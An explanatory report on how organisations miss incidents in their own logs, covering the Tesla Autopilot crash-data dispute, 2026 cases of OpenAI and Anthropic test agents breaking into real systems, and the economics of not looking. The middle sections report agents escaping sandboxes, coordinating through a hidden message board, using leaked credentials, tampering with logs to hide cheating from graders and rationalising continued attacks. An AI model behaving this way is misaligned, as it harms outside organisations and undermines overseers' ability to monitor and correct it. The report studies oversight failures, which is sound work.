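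The plaintiffs recovered the data because the Highway Patrol had kept the two computers for five years. The plaintiffs obtained the computers in August 2024 and brought in a self-described hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data. Tesla proposed turning on the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. Greentheonly objected because starting it could set off software updates, which might overwrite deleted files. Deleting a file typically removes only the reference to it, and the contents remain until something else overwrites them.

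The two sides eventually agreed terms, and experts copied the computer's entire memory chip without starting the computer normally. Thadani and Siddiqui report that within minutes of opening the copy, Greentheonly found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot, as well as key data marked for deletion. Over the next few days he made an augmented video showing that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, those distances gave the car a little under two seconds and a little over one second before reaching them. The plaintiffs said that other log data, which Tesla had withheld, would show its radar detecting the parked car from over 350 feet, nearly four seconds away.

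Tesla then admitted that it had the snapshot all along. The plaintiffs accused it of deceiving the police investigator, trying to delete the copy on its servers and later trying to overwrite the one in the car. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective. Tesla called the failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight in circumstances it had never faced. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, later said the company had been "clumsy" and would never have hidden data that helped its case.

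In April 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused both requests. Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but did not find enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. The plaintiffs also had the data more than three months before trial, in time for their experts to use it. Bloom ordered Tesla to pay the fees and costs of obtaining and analysing the snapshot.

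That ruling is the best available judgment of Tesla's motives, since Bloom had reviewed depositions and arguments from both sides. It does not exclude concealment, because the penalties the plaintiffs wanted require strong proof of bad faith. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy, yet Tesla eventually found the data on its own servers. Perhaps someone removed one copy, or the reference to it, while the underlying files survived. That would also explain why the search of the index failed, but not the reason for the deletion.

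### The verdict and the appeal

Both sides used the recovered data at trial. Smith told the jury that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued from the same video that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The recovered log did not settle how to divide the blame or exactly what Autopilot was doing. Before trial, the parties still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off Autopilot's speed control and emergency braking.

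In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has filed a brief supporting Tesla. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

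In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) noted that Bloom had ruled its handling of data after the crash irrelevant to punitive damages because it had not caused the injuries, so the $200 million should not be read as a penalty for losing a log. But Tesla also argued that the jury should never have heard about the missing data and that hearing about it had prejudiced the case. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". The size of any effect is unknown because the jury did not have to explain its figures.

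### When the defendant searches its own records

By Tesla's account, its staff searched in good faith, found nothing under either identifier and reported that the data did not exist. Even if this is true, the plaintiffs would have gone to trial without the snapshot if the Highway Patrol had thrown the computers away. An empty search result can mean that there is no record, the index is wrong or someone searched badly, and only someone with access to the system can tell which.

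A deliberate cover-up would have looked much the same from outside, so better rules against concealment would solve only part of the problem. A court could ask a company to explain how it searched, or let an independent expert repeat the search. In this case the outside check was a second copy in police storage, which also made the plaintiffs' request far more precise and the file much harder to miss. According to Electrek, the recovered material included the snapshot's file name, its path on Tesla's server and a checksum, a short code that identifies a file's exact contents.

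Few injured people could count on getting a second copy of the crash data, because the plaintiffs needed preserved hardware, a rare specialist and lawyers willing to spend years on the dispute. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data and that he could not recover it from a similar crash today. If he is right, later plaintiffs will depend more heavily on Tesla's own search for the data.

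The case is weak evidence of how often such searches fail. Tesla says it has produced similar data in other lawsuits, and one failure among many successful searches would suggest a much lower failure rate than one among three or four. Crash data also doesn't always count against the manufacturer. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

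Cases that reach a verdict are also atypical. Before the Miami trial, Tesla had won two lawsuits over alleged design flaws and settled at least four others. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo said they had turned down a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened. In September 2026, Tesla settled another case, over a fatal Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck, before a jury could hear it (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The logs in settled cases may be more or less damaging to Tesla than the one from Key Largo, and outsiders usually cannot find out.

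## How did AI developers miss incidents recorded in their own transcripts?

A developer that tests its own AI agents has the transcripts, can read them without asking permission, and has AI models that can search them quickly. Yet in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests, and in most of the publicly known cases the developer found out weeks or months later.

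Most of these agents were taking an evaluation, a test of what a model can do. In a test of hacking skill, the agent has to break into a practice target inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Developers often switch off some safeguards for such tests to measure the model's full ability, so the sandbox becomes the main barrier between a practice attack and a real one. If an agent gets onto the internet from a sandbox without permission, that is a serious warning, even if it does no harm there.

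### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

From July 11 to 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The first clear warning had come more than six weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in separate training runs began leaving notes for one another in May on an internal server that OpenAI had provided for installing software. In the first note, on May 12, an agent asked for a missing file. By May 26, some agents had also found a way onto the internet. Around that date, an internal team noticed an agent using the server as a message board, as well as instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

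The next warning came on June 27, when a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The on-call responders traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. They saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

That decision was harder to get right at the time than it looks now. Agents told to attack things will set off security alarms even when a test is going as planned, and a test that is halted at every alarm can't be completed. But the responders had seen agents on separate tasks co-operating, which nobody had planned for.

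Late on July 4 the agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day and found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, saved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. By the end of July 8 agents were on the internet again and had built a second message board.

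The repair closed some routes through the server and let the same kind of agent resume looking for others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, offers a partial explanation. The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant, although the internal team had seen the board in May and the on-call responders had seen it in June.

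Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert. Responders traced this one to ExploitGym too, and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Both companies had been investigating the same intruder. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

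OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to notice and act on several warnings. Stopping the evaluation on June 27 would have ended one set of runs, but the model mainly responsible had trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access, and it probably learned some of its habits then. The observation in late May was a more valuable warning because a thorough follow-up could have led OpenAI to the training runs themselves.

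OpenAI also had transcripts of those runs. When it reviewed them after the incident, it found that complex cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased during training, and that some agents had received rewards for such behaviour. The company had been monitoring agents' written reasoning for some time, but mainly when its own staff used coding agents, and much less in research runs like these.

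The reasoning was also easy to interpret. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent noted that it was using a leaked credential against a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Anyone who read that transcript that day could have seen the problem without special training.

Unlike infusion pumps and cars, some of the agents also tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the software that graded them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. However, the secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. A developer can't assume that its logs will stay intact if the agents being logged can reach the systems that produce them.

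On June 27, staff seem to have let the evaluation run because they were unsure. OpenAI has since changed its policy and now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Nearly all of this history comes from OpenAI, though the security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But the purpose of that work was to study what the agents did and why. OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff handled the warnings.

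### What Anthropic found in a day

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether the same thing had happened in its own tests. On July 23 it stopped all cybersecurity evaluations and began searching the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents involving six runs and three organisations.

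Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. A third, internal model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

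The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built these evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Inadequate review is a risk whenever two organisations can read the same log, since each may assume that the other is checking it.

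The earliest of these transcripts dated from April. Once someone had a question to investigate, finding the answer in the transcripts took about a day, so the work of reading them doesn't explain the delay very well. Anthropic had kept the transcripts and could search them, but until OpenAI's disclosure it had no particular reason to look, because it believed the test environments were sealed.

Human readers would have struggled to find the affected runs, which numbered six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That is even rarer than the hypothetical rate of one in 10,000 used earlier. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would have needed about 3,900 hours, or roughly two working years, to find each one. Ten minutes is optimistic, since each of these runs lasted at least ten hours.

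In its account of August 31, Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations, some of them in real time, but in general "only conducted automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact". Outside evaluations, such as those built by Irregular, were the largest gap in this monitoring.

A sample is useful for estimating how often agents do something common, but it can easily miss rare events. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. If the company had reviewed a random 10% of transcripts (an invented figure), the chance of including at least one of the seven would have been 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The chance of including at least one run from each of the four incidents would have been about one in 3,000, because three of them consisted of a single run. With a 1% sample, the chance of including any of the seven falls to 7%. Reviewers would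 also have had to recognise the incidents in the transcripts they read.

Even a correct flag did not always lead to action. Anthropic also uses software to check the environments in which it trains models, because a task that a model can pass by cheating may teach it to cheat. A person had to review every flagged environment, and by the spring of 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could fix them. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use for longer. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use.

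### The incident that the first search missed

The fourth incident happened in January, three months before the earliest of the others. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic found the transcript in August while gathering material for METR, which was preparing an outside investigation.

Anthropic had used an AI agent for its July search and limited the search to transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts from other environments that also turned out to be online. Anthropic's mistake about which environments were online had allowed the incidents to happen, and a similar mistake then caused the search to miss one of them. Tesla had a comparable problem when its staff looked for the Key Largo snapshot using an index that did not lead to it.

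Anthropic then used automated scans to widen the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. It found the same four incidents and no others that were similarly severe or worse. This is much stronger evidence than the July result, but it still depends on what the scans were designed to detect, mainly signs of internet access.

### Reading the words and mistaking the motive

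In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure of the models to act as their developers intend). The main evidence was Claude's written reasoning, in which it repeatedly described the internet as part of a simulation. If Claude really believed that, the remedy was mostly to seal the sandbox.

By September Anthropic had tested the explanation. Its researchers edited the evidence in the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points. When the edits made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it usually continued anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the run, without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of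 a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The reruns also weakened some evidence that newer models behave better. In July Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model stopped attacking when it realised its target was real. When the researchers reran that transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

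The transcripts accurately recorded what the models wrote and did, and Anthropic's first readers took the written reasoning as a reliable account of the cause. This matters most for choosing a remedy, because sealing the sandbox does not correct a model that finds reasons to continue.

### Telling the people affected

On June 18 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It had earlier failed to obtain non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

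OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after the Hugging Face attack led it to review what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, about the incident on September 10. The five-paragraph email went to an inbox where the public can report security problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

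The agency checked that inbox once a day. Its security team saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed on September 15 that the vulnerability was real. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident only nine days after the email. Australia caused some of the delay, but it is reasonable to expect a company that has broken into a government system to report it by phone.

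In ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that OpenAI took "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it held off because it wanted to give a full account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

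Disclosing an incident quickly can lead to mistakes. Within three days, Anthropic had told the organisations it could reach, and six weeks later it had to correct part of its public explanation. But the error concerned Claude's motives, and an organisation with a vulnerable website mainly needs to know where the vulnerability is. The vulnerability in the Medicare portal was still there in mid-September, and had apparently stayed open for the whole month in which OpenAI knew about it and the agency did not.

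In a milder case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 on July 18 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information on a case. Anthropic discovered this on September 28. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard of it from Anthropic on October 7. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

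Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a wider group of incidents as having had minimal impact and being much less severe than the break-ins. That seems fair, although it was lucky that the tip went to spam. The case also shows the limits of searching for one kind of failure. Looking for an unexpected internet connection was the wrong way to find it, because the task involved real webpages from the start.

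### How long each case took

The table gives each incident's detection lag and notification lag. Where a company has given only a month or a latest possible date, it gives the lag as a range or a limit.

| Incident (2026) | Happened | Developer recognised it | Affected party told | Detection lag | Notification lag | What prompted the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 20 | July 20 | 9 days | Same day | Security alert, then a match with Hugging Face's own findings |
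| OpenAI agent in Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | The Hugging Face incident |
| Claude, first three incidents | Earliest in April | July 24 | July 27, except one not yet reached | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude, fourth incident | January | August | By September 9 | 6 to 8 months | Under 6 weeks | Assembling transcripts for METR |
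| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | 72 days | 9 days | Review of evaluations and internal use |

The Medicare dates give the 84 days usually quoted, but the access happened on June 19 in Australian time, which makes the total 83 days.

The nine-day figure for Hugging Face makes OpenAI look faster than it was. It covers the time from the first confirmed break-in to the day OpenAI connected it with its own agents. Counted from around May 26, when a team noticed unauthorised internet access, the delay is about 55 days. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but this is also less impressive than it looks, because Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion and only didn't know who was responsible.

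In every other row, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Even in the Australian case, where the public argument was about the late email, up to 55 of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total to about 58 days. If OpenAI had instead found the incident within three days and still taken 29 days to send the email, the total would have been about 32 days.

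Victims did not reliably detect the incidents either. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed nothing, and the Philadelphia police were unaware of their tip. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but its investigation began with OpenAI's email. For incidents like these, the developer's transcript may be the only record that anyone is likely to connect with an AI agent.

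### Unopened, misunderstood or not passed on

Anthropic's four incidents were missed mainly because nobody opened the logs. The same was true of the false tip and, until August, the Medicare case. Anthropic's automated reviews may have sampled some of these transcripts, but there is no sign that anyone examined the relevant ones before the searches that found them. OpenAI's training transcripts also went largely unopened while the agents' habits worsened.

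OpenAI misunderstood the two later warnings it received before the attack. On June 27 responders saw the message board and judged that the evaluation could continue. On July 5 they correctly identified a compromised server but treated it as a server fault rather than as evidence about the agents. Anthropic made similar mistakes when it first explained Claude's motives and when its reviewers dismissed correct flags.

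The late May observation is harder to classify. The team recognised that the internet access was not allowed, but not taking that finding further was a failure to report only if the team knew how much it mattered. OpenAI says the wider implications were not yet understood, so the team may also have misjudged them. The Medicare incident is clearer. By August 12 at the latest, OpenAI had a finding that Services Australia needed, and it did not pass it on for 29 days.

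Anthropic therefore needed something to prompt it to search its transcripts earlier, without waiting for a competitor's incident. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had already looked at the right events three times by July 5. A rule about which findings should stop an evaluation and who must be told about them would have helped more than extra alerts. OpenAI's report supports this by explaining that strange behaviour by agents does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. If no team is responsible for an odd finding, it can easily go no further than the person who saw it.

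### Flags that were never logged

In Anthropic's contractor chats, one setting switched off both the filters and the logging of flagged exchanges, so reviewers had no flags to ignore or misjudge. This case fits none of the three meanings of "unread", and more reviewers or better training would not have helped. Such a failure is particularly hard to notice because the review queue would also be empty if every contractor had behaved perfectly.

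An operator can guard against this by checking the number of flags as well as their contents. If similar platforms regularly produce a few flags and one produces none over millions of chats, somebody should find out why. Anyone who searched only the existing flags, however thoroughly, would wrongly conclude that nothing had happened. The operator could also occasionally send a harmless test message through each platform to check that a flag arrives. If the chats survive, software can recheck them and identify the ones it would have flagged.

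### The incidents that became public

The cases in the table are a selected sample, because somebody had to find each incident and the company then had to disclose it or expect that someone else would. More serious incidents are probably more likely to be found and disclosed, since they leave more traces and are harder to keep quiet. There were certainly other incidents. Axios notes that Meta also disclosed that one of its models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 with non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

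Companies also set their own thresholds for disclosing incidents. OpenAI initially judged that its agent's contact with the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its threshold because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That judgment may well have been right, but outsiders can check it only if they learn about the case some other way.

Public incident counts are an unreliable way to compare developers. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts gave it more to disclose than a company that had searched nothing, so a count would make that company look safer. The lags are also biased, because the table includes an incident only after somebody has found it. The 2026 incidents that will take longest to discover are not in it yet.

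## When does an operator gain by not looking?

Many logs go unread through neglect, but an operator can also be better off not knowing what its logs contain. Someone who reads them may find something the operator must then report, repair or defend in court.

### A simple cost model

An operator that cares only about its own money gains from reading a log when

p(B + sH − L) > c

Here c is the cost of reading the log, and p is the chance that it contains an incident. B is the operator's gain from fixing the problem. L is the cost that the operator incurs by learning of the incident and would otherwise have escaped. H is the added penalty for not having looked, which the operator pays only if outsiders find the incident anyway, and s is the chance that they will.

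If L is larger than B + sH, the bracket is negative, and even a free, perfect reader would leave the operator worse off. A higher p then increases the loss, so the more strongly operators suspect a problem, the more reason they have not to read the log.

The public also cares about D, the harm to outsiders that a fix would prevent. Fines and damages mostly move money from one party to another, so reading is worthwhile for the public roughly when p(B + D) > c, though the public's sum should also include the parts and labour in a recall, which are a real cost. The public will usually want more reading than the operator does, because the operator leaves out D and counts L against reading.

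Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, which gives a real value for p. If each review costs $2, the whole search would cost about $282,000, so each harmful run found must be worth about $47,000 to the operator to justify it. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, and counting them as one incident doubles the cost to about $94,000 per incident. If a person paid $60 an hour spent ten minutes on each transcript, the search would cost about $235,000 per harmful run.

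In an invented example, B is $100,000, H is $500,000, s is 10% and L is $120,000. Finding a harmful run is then worth $30,000 to the operator, which is less than $47,000, so the operator doesn't read the logs. If D is $200,000, the same discovery is worth $300,000 to the public. Halving the price of a review would make reading worthwhile for the operator. But if L were $200,000, finding the run would be worth minus $50,000 to the operator, who wouldn't read the logs even if reviews were free.

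B is hard to estimate because one discovery can prevent many later incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner, so finding the first could have led to a fix for the rest. The price per transcript matters more as the search widens. At $2 each, 481 million transcripts would cost $962 million, or $137 million for each of the seven harmful runs. At a tenth of a cent each, the cost per harmful run would be about $69,000.

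Anthropic's behaviour does not fit a purely selfish operator very well. The two victims it first reached had noticed nothing, which suggests that s was low, yet the company told them and published the results. OpenAI's disclosure had probably raised Anthropic's estimate of p, and perhaps of H, since failing to check after a competitor's incident would look bad. But people who run companies may also care about harm to strangers, and so include some of D in their calculation.

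### How knowledge becomes expensive

Many reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of a problem. US medical device makers have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. European data-protection law allows 72 hours after a company learns of a breach, and some new deadlines for AI incidents have a similar trigger. Regulators can't reasonably expect a report of something nobody knows about, but this trigger gives operators a reason to leave logs unread, because a log that nobody opens doesn't start the deadline. Under the device rules, a complaint can start the 30 days once any employee recognises a reportable event in it, even if no manager has seen it.

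Investigating an incident also creates a written record. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery, and an engineer's memo explaining a defect is much more useful to a plaintiff than raw sensor readings. The company may also have to recall the product because of what the memo shows, which can cost far more than the investigation did.

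In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) describe how the brewer Coors reviewed its own emissions in Colorado and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed the violations, which the state would never have known about otherwise, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines based on that disclosure.

Their formal model shows why ordinary fines don't solve this. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm's factory does $100,000 of harm, and the regulator has a 50% chance of catching it if the firm has investigated and 20% if it hasn't. The fine must be $200,000 for a firm that has investigated to expect to pay for the full harm. But a firm that hasn't investigated then expects to pay only $40,000. If the repair costs $60,000, society would gain $40,000 from it, but the firm would lose $20,000 by discovering that it was needed.

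The firm does even worse if it finds a harm that isn't worth fixing. If the repair costs $150,000, the firm would leave the problem alone, but looking would still raise its expected fine from $40,000 to $100,000. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that negligence rules, which fine a firm only when it should have made the repair, remove this second distortion but leave the first.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark remedy is a higher fine for firms that did not investigate. In the example, the fine would be $500,000, so that a 20% chance of being caught also costs $100,000 on average. The extra $300,000 is H in the cost model. Regulators seldom know how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest judging by signs such as whether the firm disclosed the violation, what it did to correct it, and how the regulator learned of it.

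Whether an operator gains by not looking depends on whether looking makes it easier to catch. In an earlier model by the economist Steven Shavell, it doesn't, and ordinary liability for harm gives firms the right incentive to investigate. Incident logs could fit either case, because the record exists before anyone reads it. If an injured person can obtain and decode the log, the operator adds little to its risk by reading it first, but reading may add a great deal if only the operator can find the file, as was nearly the case with Tesla's snapshot.

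### What makes ignorance expensive

One source of H is that a court can find a company negligent for failing to discover a danger that a reasonably careful company would have found. This rule works best where there is an accepted standard of care. A hospital that ignored its pump logs could defend itself by pointing out that most other hospitals do the same.

Courts can also penalise a company that destroys evidence, sometimes by telling the jury to assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable. In US federal courts, the duty to keep electronic records generally begins when a lawsuit is under way or reasonably foreseeable. An operator that deletes every log after 30 days, before anyone has complained, will often face no penalty. The rule therefore protects logs that nobody has opened less than logs that somebody already suspects contain evidence of a problem.

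Company directors have a duty to monitor the company's risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Such suits are hard to win, since the shareholder must show bad faith. A board can satisfy much of the duty by setting up a reporting system, even if the worst news never reaches the directors.

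The remaining incentive to look is the risk that outsiders will discover the problem, and its strength depends on how far ahead the operator plans. If the chance of discovery is 10% each year, it is 19% over two years and 65% over ten. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years may sensibly ignore a risk that the company should not.

### Philips Respironics

Philips Respironics, a US subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, made ventilators and machines that treat sleep apnoea by blowing air through a mask. Many contained a sound-damping foam that could break down and release particles and fumes into the air the patient breathed. In June 2021 the company announced a recall that covered over 15 million devices. Most of its evidence came from complaints, which are incident reports rather than logs, but someone still had to decide how thoroughly to investigate them.

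An inspector from the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, went through Philips Respironics' records later that year. FDA (2021) lists the inspector's observations, which are not the agency's final judgment. The company was already writing to its foam supplier about the problem in October 2015, and the supplier confirmed in August 2016 that the foam was likely to degrade. From April 2016 to January 2021, the company learned of possible trouble through at least 14 tests, assessments or other events.

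In April 2018 the company opened an inquiry into its Trilogy ventilators. It counted 17 complaints, rated harm as unlikely, and closed the inquiry ten weeks later without starting a formal corrective action. The inquiry did not cover the sleep-apnoea machines that used the same foam. The company told technicians to replace the foam during maintenance but, according to the inspector, did not report this correction to the FDA. An internal email that August recorded a decision to keep the foam in the Trilogy design. The company began a formal process in June 2019, and by January 2021 its own assessments described a "significant biological risk" to patients.

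The number of complaints depends heavily on who counted. The inspector searched the company's files since 2008 for eight words, including "foam", "black" and "airway", and got over 222,000 results. Many must have been unrelated to the foam, since "airway" is an ordinary word in complaints about breathing machines. In its own analysis in April 2021, the company confirmed 1,254 foam complaints since 2014, 110 of them from before the 2018 inquiry. The news organisation ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* found that Philips had withheld more than 3,700 complaints from the FDA over 11 years, despite the 30-day deadline.

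Philips said it had not believed the law required it to submit those reports, and that it later did so "out of an abundance of caution", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA's delayed action on faulty Philips breathing machines*. The company told ProPublica that it had acted as soon as it learned how significant the problem was. Philips also said that later tests found no "appreciable harm" to patients, but ProPublica obtained emails in which the FDA disputed the company's safety claims. The FDA has received 561 reports of deaths, though a report does not establish that the foam caused the death.

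In 2024 Philips agreed to stop selling new sleep-apnoea machines in the United States, under a consent decree that the Justice Department filed in federal court. It also agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle personal-injury claims, without admitting liability. Neither agreement includes a court finding on why the company waited.

The cost model fits part of this case. L was very large, because recognising the defect meant recalling millions of machines, and s must have seemed low while the complaints stayed in the company's files. But Philips Respironics did look, repeatedly commissioning tests that gave clear results. A company can therefore also avoid L after reading the complaints, by keeping an inquiry narrow or closing it early.

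The records also suggest disorder. The April 2021 analysis omitted 7 of the 17 complaints that Philips had counted in 2018, even though the company was by then close to announcing the recall and had less to gain from missing them. An earlier search of the FDA's public database found only three relevant reports, although at least 14 of the 17 complaints had led to one. FDA inspectors had also cited Philips for not handing over reports about CT scanners and defibrillators, which could mean either a habit of concealment or a poor reporting system. The decision to keep the foam is harder to explain as disorder, because tests had already confirmed the problem.

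### Does legal protection make people look?

If fear of lawsuits stops organisations from investigating, the law could reduce L by keeping their findings out of court. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 takes this approach in healthcare. A hospital can send incident reports and analyses to a patient safety organisation, a body that studies them and advises its members. Material the hospital prepares for this purpose is confidential, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain it. The protection excludes the patient's medical record and other original information, so it probably covers an engineer's analysis of a pump log but not the log itself.

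The hospitals that take part like the programme. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a survey by the US health department's inspector general, found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of these, 83% called the legal protection a very important reason, and 80% thought the feedback had helped prevent further events. One hospital found and fixed a faulty device after its organisation alerted members to the fault. However, the survey collected the opinions of hospitals that had chosen to join, and it did not measure whether they investigated more than they would have anyway.

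Uncertainty about the protection was a factor in the decision for nearly three quarters of the hospitals that did not take part, but 87% cited the workload and 97% thought the programme duplicated other safety efforts. In the cost model, c was at least as common an objection as L.

The Act also reduced L less than Congress intended. Kentucky's supreme court ruled in 2014 that the Act did not protect incident reports that state law required hospitals to create, and Florida's ruled similarly in 2017. A hospital deciding whether to investigate can't be sure how a court will rule years later.

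HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme's promise "remains unfulfilled" after 20 years, despite successes in some regions and hospital groups. The Act created a national database to combine what hospitals learned, but only 3 of the 44 organisations working with hospitals sent it data in 2022. The database received about 200,000 reports, while one organisation collects 500,000 a year. Medical care harmed 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients in 2008 and 25% in 2018. The small drop is disappointing, but it's a crude test of the Act because many other things affect the rate of harm. According to HHS OIG, the agency in charge had acted on two of the report's four recommendations by March 2026, including one for clearer explanations of how it protects the data.

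Environmental law offers a better comparison because American states adopted different rules. Guerrero and Innes studied industries across the states from 1989 to 2003. Laws that kept self-audits confidential or gave limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently by encouraging firms to audit themselves. Sweeping immunity increased pollution because firms had less reason to prevent it. The evidence comes from factories, and states that pass such laws may differ in other ways, but it suggests that modest protection can help.

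Protection may also lead operators to disclose mainly the findings that would do them little harm. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for firms that find, disclose and promptly correct their own violations. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that the violations firms disclosed were minor compared with those the agency's own audits uncovered.

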